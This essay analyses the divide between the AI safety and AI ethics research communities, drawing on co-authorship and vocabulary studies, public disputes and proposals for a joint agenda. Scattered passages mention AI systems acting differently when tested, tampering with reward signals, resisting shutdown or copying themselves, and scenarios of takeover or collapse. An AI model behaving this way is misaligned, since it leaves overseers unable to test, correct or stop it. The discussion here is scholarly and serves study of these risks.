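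People who use this reply rarely mention that it also undercuts the claim that extinction belongs in a category of its own. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. If only the eight billion people alive now count, the comparison is reversed, because the first war kills 7.92 billion of them and the second kills another 80 million. Extinction is then the worst point on a continuous scale, with no special threshold just before it, and a disaster that killed 80 million people in poor countries would be a hundredth as bad.

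So people who justify a focus on existential risk by appealing to those alive today lose the main reason for counting only threats to all of humanity as catastrophes. They can still put extinction first if it is likely enough, but they have to compare it with smaller and more certain harms. Tegmark tried to avoid this comparison when Democracy Now! asked him in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of every problem, including cancer, and it doesn't help us decide which to work on now.

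The burden of guarding against a danger that everyone shares can fall mostly on a few people. Safety training that protects everyone could make a chatbot worse for speakers of African American English. A long pause in AI development would harm a patient waiting for a new antibiotic more than it would harm a healthy person. Neither harm is a decisive objection to the precaution, but the people affected could reasonably expect to be consulted.

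## Why do the two communities talk past each other?

A person can fear human extinction and also want hospital software to treat Black patients fairly. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics even distrust many of the same companies. Yet the two groups seldom work together, and when they argue, they often answer claims the other side didn't make.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

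A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed if they came from both. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors by combining the scores of their papers, and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If these people had chosen partners without regard to camp, roughly half of collaborations would have been within the same camp.

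However, Roytburg and Miller also classed 51 percent of the same authors as mixed, which suggests that the two communities aren't completely separate. The share is high partly because it was very easy to qualify. Someone with nine safety papers and one paper containing a single ethics keyword would count as mixed. If every paper had a one in ten chance of being mixed, 41 percent of authors with five papers would have written at least one. Many of the mixed authors may be ordinary safety or ethics researchers who wrote one mixed paper.

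The rest of the explanation is that Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either left mixed authors out of the 83.1 percent figure or assigned each of them to the nearer camp. They report that safety researchers did 73.5 percent of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2 percent of theirs with other ethics researchers. For every 100 partnerships between the camps, those percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 partnerships are within a camp. That is 83.1 percent, the same as the reported figure, which leaves no room for a third group.

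The second is more likely. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would make at least one of them a mixed author. The 83.1 percent therefore seems to mean that people who lean towards one field mostly write with others who lean the same way. It can't mean that most collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which is how Roytburg and Miller describe it.

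Roytburg and Miller's claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. They write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections, but their detailed results are about authors. The shortest chain of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passes through the best-connected 5 percent of authors 88.1 percent of the time. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and this has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

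A better measure is the share of pairs of safety and ethics researchers who are linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. That share is 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. The divide is real, but on this measure it removes only about a fifth of the connections that would otherwise exist. A lack of joint papers also doesn't prove hostility. Cardiologists and cancer specialists don't often write papers together either, and nobody takes that as a sign of conflict.

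### Different vocabularies, growing similarity

Researchers who never write papers together may still study the same things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and other researchers.

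The two communities use quite different vocabularies. Ethics papers use words such as "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" (a person's ability to challenge or change an automated decision). Safety papers use terms such as "catastrophic risks", "backdoor attacks" and "unlearning" (making a model forget something).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. Over the years, the two sets of papers became more alike, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. This counts against the view that AI safety has been drawing AI ethics toward its own concerns.

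The convergence in the two fields' language doesn't prove that they are coming to care about the same things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers now use AI to help write their papers, which may be making everyone's prose more alike. Safety researchers have also started writing about chatbots, as ethics researchers do, and two papers about chatbots will share many words even if they address different concerns. Silva and Oduro found that hardly any safety abstracts mention race, which suggests that the convergence has limits.

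Ethics and safety researchers may want different things even when they study the same subject. When studying transparency, an ethics researcher typically wants an explanation that somebody can use, such as what a person refused a loan should change before applying again. A safety researcher wants to know what happened inside the model, and might be satisfied with an answer that no loan applicant could understand. Both groups also want to know what data a company trained its model on. Ethics researchers ask whether the company had any right to the data and who is accountable for it, while safety researchers ask what the model has memorised and what it can now do.

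One of the researchers, working alone, sorted all 3,550 papers by topic, so the exact boundaries between topics depend on one person's judgment. But the pattern helps explain why a conference session on transparency could please both communities without either learning much from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this compartmentalised coexistence. The British government's arrangement at Bletchley was a political version of it, in which one institution took on catastrophic risks and others were supposed to deal with discrimination.

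### Was there ever one field to split?

Roytburg and Miller call the separation between AI safety and AI ethics a schism. Emily Bender had already objected to the term in July 2023, in her essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". The word implies that the two fields were once united, which she denies.

The history supports her, since AI safety began with arguments about future machines, while AI ethics grew out of audits of products on sale and older research on technology and society. Even "Concrete Problems", the engineers' 2016 paper, mentioned fairness as a related subject but left it to others. The two studies of published papers can't show a split, since they start in 2018 and 2020. If anything, growing similarity between the fields is evidence against a schism.

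The word matters because it affects who is supposed to compromise. It implies that the two fields were once one and should reunite, which would require Bender to join people whose central concern she regards as fantasy. Her point doesn't settle whether the fields should cooperate, though. Doctors and sewer engineers belong to different professions, and cities needed both to get rid of cholera.

Bender (2026) also objects to the term "AI", arguing in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It began as a way to sell a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956, and people now apply it to chess programs, translation software, face matching, chatbots and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. She describes these as separate systems built for separate purposes. They are less separate than they were, since one general-purpose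 model can now translate, write code and describe photographs, but the ambiguity of the term still causes misunderstanding. A safety researcher who says that AI could kill everyone is thinking of a future system that can do nearly anything people can, but the claim may sound ridiculous to someone who works on hiring software. An ethics researcher who says that AI is already hurting people may mean a formula for predicting hospital bills.

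### Six words that change meaning

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, found so many problems with the usual terms that they discussed vocabulary first. The table is a rough guide to six words that often cause confusion, though many people in each community use them in the other community's sense.

| Word | In arguments about extinction | In AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
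| Risk | How likely an outcome is and how bad it would be | A danger that some people impose on others |
| Existential | Threatening all of humanity | Threatening the existence of a particular person or community |
| Safety | Keeping powerful systems from causing a disaster | Also protection from discrimination, wrongful arrest and abuse |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries and losses, which one can add up | Also unfair treatment, even if nobody is injured |
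| Real | Possible, and likely enough to worry about | Already happening |
| Speculative | Not yet observed | Not supported by good evidence |

The headline of Lennard's September column contrasted executives' doomsaying with "real, existing harms", where the two adjectives look interchangeable. A danger can be real before it hurts anyone, like an unexploded bomb under a playground. Marcus makes this distinction. The subtitle of his article lists harms that AI is already causing, then "many real risks", and then "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He objects to the prediction of extinction by 2030 because he thinks it won't happen. Telling him that future dangers matter too wouldn't answer him, because he already agrees. Lennard mainly objects to what the warnings let executives avoid talking about, which an estimate of the probability of extinction wouldn't address.

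The word "speculative" conflates when a harm happens with how strong the evidence for it is. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia hasn't happened, but there is excellent evidence that the bombs work. Claims about the present can also be guesswork. Very few employers in New York have published the required audits of their hiring software, so anyone who says how many applicants the software has wrongly rejected is speculating about something already happening.

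The word "safety" causes resentment because using it to exclude discrimination implies that biased policing doesn't endanger anyone. The Maryland student whom police handcuffed over a packet of crisps presumably felt endangered. Safety researchers themselves have used the word inconsistently. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, one of them recalls a colleague who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and says the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

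Bristow and colleagues find the supposedly neutral terms just as misleading. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon be over and that people who work on it are short-sighted. Calling extinction a "long-term" problem flatters the people who worry about it, and is an odd term for something Hubinger thinks could happen within a decade. Calling a hiring program that rejects women "misaligned" makes it sound as if it only needs a technical adjustment.

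### What each side says about the other

Bristow and colleagues also collected each side's complaints. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to show that they are describing stereotypes. They withheld seven references and the names of everyone who had advised them, because the subject was too sensitive. This is unusual in an academic paper and a sign of how bitter the argument had become.

People in AI ethics often accuse the AI safety community of hype, guesswork and undue influence. They also say it is too uniform a group to speak for humanity and has never quite described how AI would kill everyone. They remember that some people lost their jobs for raising concerns about algorithms while the AI safety community was persuading governments of its ideas.

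The Alignment community accuses the Ethics community of dismissing catastrophe without an argument. Its members say they hear insults instead, such as "fetish" and "fearmongering", and that people are punished socially and professionally for raising a serious concern. They think that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI may be like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic. Roytburg and Miller add an engineer's complaint that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model. Some are, but Obermeyer's team told a manufacturer exactly what to change.

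Most of these complaints address different questions. The AI ethics community often discusses who is speaking and who pays them, while the alignment community discusses whether an argument is sound. If one person says that AI safety researchers are too much alike, and another replies that nobody has refuted instrumental convergence, both may be right. A field of very similar people can have a good argument and still overlook things that matter.

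A less obvious misunderstanding is about whether superintelligence is inevitable. Bristow and colleagues say that the Ethics camp believes developers have a great deal of control over AI's effects on the world, and holds them responsible for those effects. The Alignment camp thinks that competition between companies and countries takes much of that control away. A safety researcher who says that superintelligence is coming may mean it as a forecast. An ethics researcher may take this as an excuse, since particular companies have chosen to build it. When the ethics researcher replies that nobody has to build it, the safety researcher may hear a naive prediction that nobody will.

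The caricatures are cruder. In the podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) describes the origins of the rationalist movement as "a Harry Potter sex cult in Berkeley". (Yudkowsky wrote Harry Potter fan fiction.) The cover of *The AI Con*, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, answers "no" to the question of whether AI is going to take over the world and presents the fear as a symptom of corporate hype. Readers who fear extinction would see their whole position dismissed on the cover.

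A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says that reading *The AI Con* is like travelling back to a world of "peak woke", and derisively quotes a passage that calls a famous thought experiment "othering". The review also makes a much better criticism, that the book's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020. Doubts about AI's abilities have aged badly, though the book's account of how AI affects workers could still be right. But a reader who has just been invited to laugh at the book's politics may not be in the mood to hear the better criticism.

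### Three groups, not two

Some of these mistakes are easier to understand once a third group, the accelerationists, is included. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* imagines future historians struggling to follow the debate. They find that ethics people think safety people are the same as accelerationists and hate them, that accelerationists think safety people are the same as ethics people and hate them, and that safety people want to be friends with everybody.

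The joke flatters the safety people, but both mistakes have a basis. Here are the typical positions of the three groups:

| | Will AI soon be far more powerful? | Could it end humanity? | Should governments restrain AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Yes | No | No |
| Existential-risk researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI ethics critics | No | No | Yes |

Each pair of groups agrees on one question and disagrees on the other two. An ethics critic who cares most about exaggerated claims will notice that the other two groups both expect AI to be enormously powerful. Scroll.in's article on Bender and Hanna's book repeats their view that AI boosters and doomers are "two sides of the same coin". An accelerationist who cares most about regulation will notice that the other two groups both want it.

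At the Munk Debate on AI, held in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people and thinks we can keep them under control, while Mitchell doubted that such machines were close to being built. LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion from nearly opposite views of the technology, so a listener who assumed they agreed about the technology would have misunderstood at least one of them.

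The ethics critics make a logical mistake when they treat safety and acceleration as the same thing, but someone who judges movements by their results has some reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly by people who said they were worried about dangerous AI, and both companies then helped to speed up its development.

### Facts, evidence, values and power

Suppose somebody proposes to pay for research on extinction before paying for audits of biased software. Four people might object for four different reasons:

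- Superintelligence is a long way off, if anyone can build it at all. This is a disagreement about fact.
- The probabilities are guesses, and guesses shouldn't decide where money goes. This is about evidence.
- People who are already badly off should come first. This is about values.
- The money would go to friends of the AI companies, who would then decide what everyone else should be afraid of. This is about power.

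Safety researchers often reply to all four people with evidence that AI is progressing fast. News of a startling advance might change the first person's mind, but it wouldn't change the third's, and it would probably make the fourth more worried.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure which kinds of disagreement matter most. They used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series popular with technologists, and to break each argument into premises, sorted into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the point where each pair's reasoning first conflicted.

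On existential risk, the results were as follows:

| Type of premise | Share expected if all types were equally divisive | Actual share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about how AI works and what will happen next. Some of the dispute was over definitions, and they disagreed much less about what would be good. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction is unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks good AI systems can defend people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance.

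On AI companions, only 25.7 percent of the optimist–pessimist pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82 percent on existential risk. One guest might say that chatbots make people less lonely and another that human company is better, and both statements can be true. Values and definitions also seemed to matter more in arguments about companions, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, not AI safety with AI ethics. An optimist on this podcast is more likely to be an engineer like LeCun than a critic like Gebru, and none of the three debates they analysed in detail was about discrimination. They also had no separate category for power. The models would have to classify the claim that a speaker is protecting an employer as one about facts or causes, even though it is about whether to trust the speaker.

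Bristow and colleagues look at the two communities and give more weight to values. They agree that one root difference is how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control, and that this drives many of the later arguments about money and urgency. But they also think Alignment's research tends to express a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future ones, while Ethics gives priority to the people who bear the most burdens now. If so, agreeing on a forecast would end only some of the dispute.

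Better communication also has limits. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which people who were worried about AI and people who weren't spent months in structured discussions of their differences. They too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Although they understood each other much better than most people who argue online, their views hardly converged.

### Gebru's question to Elon Musk

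In Duran's podcast, released in November 2026, Gebru recalls an exchange of a few sentences with Elon Musk in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. The exchange, for which she is the only source, already contained most of the later misunderstandings between the two communities.

She first asked him to explain why he was so worried that AI was an existential risk. She then asked whether climate change wasn't *the* existential risk. This second question was about priority, and it assumed a broad sense of "existential". Rising seas could make the Pacific country of Tuvalu uninhabitable, which would threaten Tuvalu's existence but not humanity's.

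Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human but that AI could. He was answering a question about definitions, namely which danger could cause complete extinction, and by Bostrom's standard his answer was relevant. But he ignored the people whom climate change will kill or drive from their homes, and he gave no reason to think that AI would do anything of the kind. If Gebru remembers his words correctly, he also judged the two dangers by different tests, considering what climate change would do but what AI could do. Ord later applied the same test to both, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. That comparison would have answered Gebru's question about priority, though she could still have asked how Ord arrived at the numbers.

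Her question had a gap of its own. Even if climate change deserved to be called existential, AI might deserve it too.

Eleven years later, Gebru explains Musk's concern by saying that billionaires think about the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. This might well explain why Musk finds extinction easier to worry about than an unfair loan decision, but it doesn't address his claim that AI could kill everyone.

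She then describes what she takes to be the coded message behind the warnings, that the machine will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. This is a claim about power, and it fits Musk and Amodei fairly well, since both have warned about AI while building it. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, because the "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the good guys. But pointing to their title would leave her real concern unanswered, because she would want to know who would enforce a ban.

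Gebru also complains that when she tells journalists magical machine gods don't exist, they ask how she knows. She replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. She may mean that no such machine exists today, and nearly every safety researcher agrees with that. But the journalists may be asking whether somebody could build one in the next ten years, which she hasn't answered. She has a good point about the burden of proof, since anyone who says such a machine exists or is coming should have to supply the evidence. Safety researchers have a different burden in mind, because they think a company building something it doesn't understand should have to show that it is safe. These two demands are compatible, and both fall on the companies.

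Gebru comes close to making the second demand herself. In October she told Democracy Now! that the public should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" instead of superintelligent ones, and that technology leaders were lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. A safety researcher could describe the July breach at Hugging Face in nearly the same words, because OpenAI's models were unreliable in the sense that they did something their developers had tried to prevent.

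Gebru and the safety researcher would still disagree about whether such faults become more dangerous as the systems improve, which is mostly a question of fact. Gebru's words suggest a shoddy product that better engineering and expensive lawsuits might fix. The safety researcher is worried about a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

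## Could one research and policy agenda serve both?

Some academics think the two communities overlap enough to share a definition of AI safety, some research, and some demands on governments. Much of the academic argument so far has been about the definition.

### How wide is AI safety?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to defining AI safety by existential risk. They think this framing may drive away people who work on making AI safe but don't share the worry about extinction, and may lead the public to think that safety researchers study nothing else. They also think that people who doubt the predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general, including ones that would protect them.

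To find out what the field contains, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,783 papers. They dropped those that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied to only one narrow use, which left 383.

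They sorted these papers into eight groups by the kind of risk they address. The most common was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that learns from wrongly labelled pictures. The second was a lack of monitoring, which includes being unable to see how a neural network reached its answer. Other papers dealt with badly specified systems, agents whose goals don't match people's preferences, robots that try something dangerous while learning, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The rarest was undesirable behaviour by the system itself, such as tampering with its own reward signal, and this group included the papers directly about existential risk.

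So people do a great deal of work on making AI safe without mentioning extinction. But the review can't show what most people who call themselves AI safety researchers care about. Its sample could include any paper about a "robust" classifier, but it excluded posts on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that leaving out the forums and most preprints limits their findings. The topics they found are also mostly engineering problems. None of their eight categories is discrimination, so this field may be little closer to Buolamwini's concerns than Yudkowsky's is.

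In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety more widely, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. This would include both "Gender Shades" and a paper on whether a superintelligence would seek power. They point out that many safety researchers already define their field in roughly this way, but then talk and act as though it were about future catastrophes. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical and policy work on both kinds of harm.

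Part of their case is that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training data contained such things. Researchers who studied only the bomb-making instructions would understand both problems less well.

The rest of their case is practical. They think a field restricted to catastrophe would prevent less harm, because it would automatically rank projects on present harms last and exclude the people who know about those harms from policy discussions. It would also reward researchers for their beliefs. If two teams ran similar experiments on today's models, only the team that said its results would carry over to more powerful systems would get credit for safety research. Companies could also advertise their concern about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would bind them now.

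Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on both kinds of harm to appear in the same journals and conferences. They say AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams. They would object to a separate discipline for extinction risk under any name, not just "safety".

### The case for staying narrow

A safety researcher might fear that a wider field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm than other work, but if it does, a wider field would still put it first. The logic is hard to fault, because someone who can choose any project can't do worse than someone limited to one kind, provided they can recognise the best one.

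Grant committees often can't serve both AI ethics and AI safety. A researcher trying to work out how to control a system that doesn't exist yet may have little to report for ten years, and so will tend to lose funding to projects whose benefits are easy to measure, whichever problem matters more.

Something like this happened at BP before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its American refineries were also safe from fires and explosions. Slips and falls are common, so they dominated the figures, and the company overlooked a rarer and much worse danger.

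Researchers who fear extinction have some reason to expect the same, since Silva and Oduro found few safety papers on catastrophic dangers. Yudkowsky and others began writing "AI notkilleveryoneism" because they were tired of hearing "AI safety" applied to rude chatbots.

But the refinery explosion supports separate measurements more than separate fields. Afterward, the oil industry created separate indicators for fires and leaks, and the same companies kept trying to prevent both kinds of accident. AI safety could likewise be a wide field that reserves some money and journal space for its hardest problem. This would break Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule that every project should compete on its merits, but would still give them most of what they want.

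### How small harms could add up to a collapse

Researchers could study extinction and discrimination within one broad field and still treat them as separate subjects. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe.

In the usual story, a superintelligence takes over abruptly. Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive risk. Ord even makes decisiveness part of what an existential catastrophe is, and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out accumulative existential risk, which builds up through many smaller AI harms. They weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She describes the process roughly as follows:

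1. AI does damage in one place. A trading program makes an error, for example, or fake videos persuade people that an election was stolen.
2. The damage spreads, because markets, governments and armies depend on one another.
3. The damage feeds on itself. A government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Society reaches a tipping point, where a shock it would once have absorbed brings it down.

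Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake video and audio have made sensible public discussion almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

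Society is still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or one another. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario makes a good case that harms can combine, but a weaker case that the result would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. But interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, not why the survivors could never rebuild, and society survived Covid-19. She also mentions accumulative *catastrophic*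 risk, a weaker version of her idea that is much easier to defend because it doesn't require permanence.

The idea joins the two concerns to some extent. It gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and disinformation. It also doesn't depend on superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can accept it.

It does less for people whose suffering doesn't threaten anyone else. Kasirzadeh says not all social harms have existential implications. Her scenario includes discriminatory profiling, but as one of several strains on society. An algorithm like the one in Obermeyer's study could deprive Black patients of care for decades without bringing civilisation any closer to collapse. If the harm to them mattered only as a step towards a collapse that affects everyone, Whittaker's complaint about the most privileged person in the world would still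 apply.

The opposite danger is that the term becomes too broad. Almost any injustice weakens society a little, so almost any could qualify as an existential risk. Kasirzadeh says that only critically significant harms count, but leaves the thresholds to later research. Until someone sets them, it will be hard to tell which harms qualify.

Accumulative risk also needs different remedies. Kasirzadeh suggests central controls on superintelligence, like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers. For accumulative risk, she suggests many separate bodies that each monitor one part of society and share what they learn.

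The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Banks gradually hold less cash in reserve, borrow from one another when they run short, and look healthy until a shock arrives that they would once have survived. Central banks now run stress tests to find such weaknesses early, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI.

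She also describes a difficulty that affects both kinds of risk. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that a government shouldn't choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new AI system may add very little risk. Suppose each one adds a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who judged them one at a time might reasonably approve every system, and after 10,000 approvals the total risk would be nearly 10 percent. People in both communities therefore have a reason to want someone to track the total risk.

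### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 paper, which compared the two fields' vocabularies, also distinguishes four ways in which people handle the divide:

| Approach | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Arguments turn into personal attacks and put off newcomers |
| Disengagement | Avoid the subject and get on with technical work | Caricatures survive because nobody examines them |
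| Compartmentalised coexistence | Attend the same meetings but divide up the work | Nobody takes on problems that belong to both fields |
| Critical bridging | Work on shared problems and say openly where they disagree | Compromise may weaken both sides' demands |

They favour critical bridging, which could mean attacking a model together to find its weaknesses, or holding workshops where each side has to answer the other's best arguments. They concentrate on shared problems because reconciling whole communities or philosophies would need a different kind of research.

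They accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence gets taken seriously. They also admit that when the two sides want incompatible things, a compromise may let companies look responsible without changing much. Critics call this safety-washing or ethics-washing.

Their evidence for bridging is that the two fields already study many of the same problems. They didn't compare how the four approaches have turned out in practice, so it's reasonable to hope that bridging will work, but they haven't shown that it does.

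### Testing the same chatbot twice

Evaluation is one of the problems Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in both fields. Researchers in each worry about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. A model may score well because the questions leaked into its training data, or because the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

If a hospital wanted a chatbot to answer patients' questions, a safety researcher would look for the worst the model could do. They would test whether someone could talk it into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and whether it behaves well only when it detects a test. An ethics researcher would be more interested in ordinary patients. They would ask whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in African American English, and whether a patient who got bad advice can find out why and complain to someone with the power to fix it.

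The safety researcher can do much of this work at a desk, given access to the model, but the ethics researcher needs to involve patients. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods involving the people affected are common in AI ethics and almost absent from AI safety.

Both researchers would benefit from test questions the developer had never seen, and from independent testers who could publish their findings without the developer's permission. A government could pay for these once and use them for both purposes, and neither researcher would have to share the other's fears.

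But a shared laboratory could do only part of the necessary testing. A model that treats everyone equally in a test may stop doing so once a hospital connects it to patient records and tells staff to rely on it. Safety testers usually want access before a company releases a model, while ethics researchers often need access after release, from the hospital as well as the company. One institute could do both kinds of testing only if the law gave it access at both the company and the hospital.

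### Where the two aims conflict

Some policies help with one problem and make the other worse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone download and run the model. Outside researchers can examine it without the developer's permission, and a university in Nairobi can adapt it to Swahili without depending on an American supplier. But anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that safety papers study open weights as a source of misuse, while ethics papers discuss them as part of a broader interest in accountability.

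The division isn't complete, since people use open image models to make fake nude pictures, which alarms ethics researchers too. A government could allow open weights up to some level of capability. That might satisfy most people about most models, but they would still disagree about the most capable ones, where the dangers of misuse and concentrated power are both greatest. Giving approved researchers private access would help with audits, though the company might then choose whom to approve.

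Another problem is that rules triggered by computing power can miss small systems that do harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention proposals to license models according to the computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would need about 300,000 years to reach that threshold. The same laptop could, in an afternoon, train a program that predicts patients' costs from insurance records and repeats the mistake in the hospital algorithm Obermeyer studied.

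A threshold for computing power is a sensible way to find the models most likely to have dangerous new abilities, but it is nearly useless for finding discrimination. Rules triggered by a model's use, such as in hiring or medical care, miss a powerful model that its developer hasn't yet put to any use. A country can have both kinds of rule, but the two aims conflict when legislators have time for only one, or when a national law based on computing power overrides local laws about use.

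Monitoring causes a more direct conflict. A company that wants to catch somebody designing a pathogen has to examine what people type into its chatbot, and most of those people will be asking about things like homework, divorce or a rash. AI ethics researchers have spent years opposing this kind of mass data collection, and a promise to look only for terrorists is unlikely to reassure them. Companies can limit how long they keep conversations and who may read them, but stronger privacy will sometimes make terrorists harder to catch.

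The most ordinary conflict is over money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, but funders can't reliably estimate that for extinction. A funder could first pay for things both fields need, such as the secret test questions, but would then have to divide the rest of its money by judgment. It should at least announce the split, so that applicants know it reflects a choice about values and who made that choice.

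### A declaration and an assembly

Campaigners have gone further than academics in trying to combine the two causes. In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. Its members wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter three years earlier, issued Hardin's announcement.

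The principle closest to AI safety would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The coalition also wants off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on AI that can copy itself or resist being shut down. Many of the other principles concern harms that AI does now. Companies would have to test a chatbot's effects on suicidal users before releasing it, label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and let people delete their personal data. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives responsible for some of the worst harms could face criminal penalties.

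So far 908 people and 313 organisations have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Meredith Whittaker also signed, which shows that a critic can work with existential-risk campaigners when their demands also cover corporate power. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed too, which suggests either that the demands have very wide appeal or that companies can accept the wording.

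The 33 principles don't mention discrimination or damage to the environment. Discrimination divides left and right in the United States much more than child safety does, and leaving it out may have been necessary to form a coalition that includes both Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. If so, it was a major concession, because AI ethics built its reputation on its work on discrimination.

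The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, noticed some of the omissions. Its technology institute endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and added a statement calling for stronger collective bargaining and protection of workers' civil rights. The institute also warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and said that nobody should concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable.

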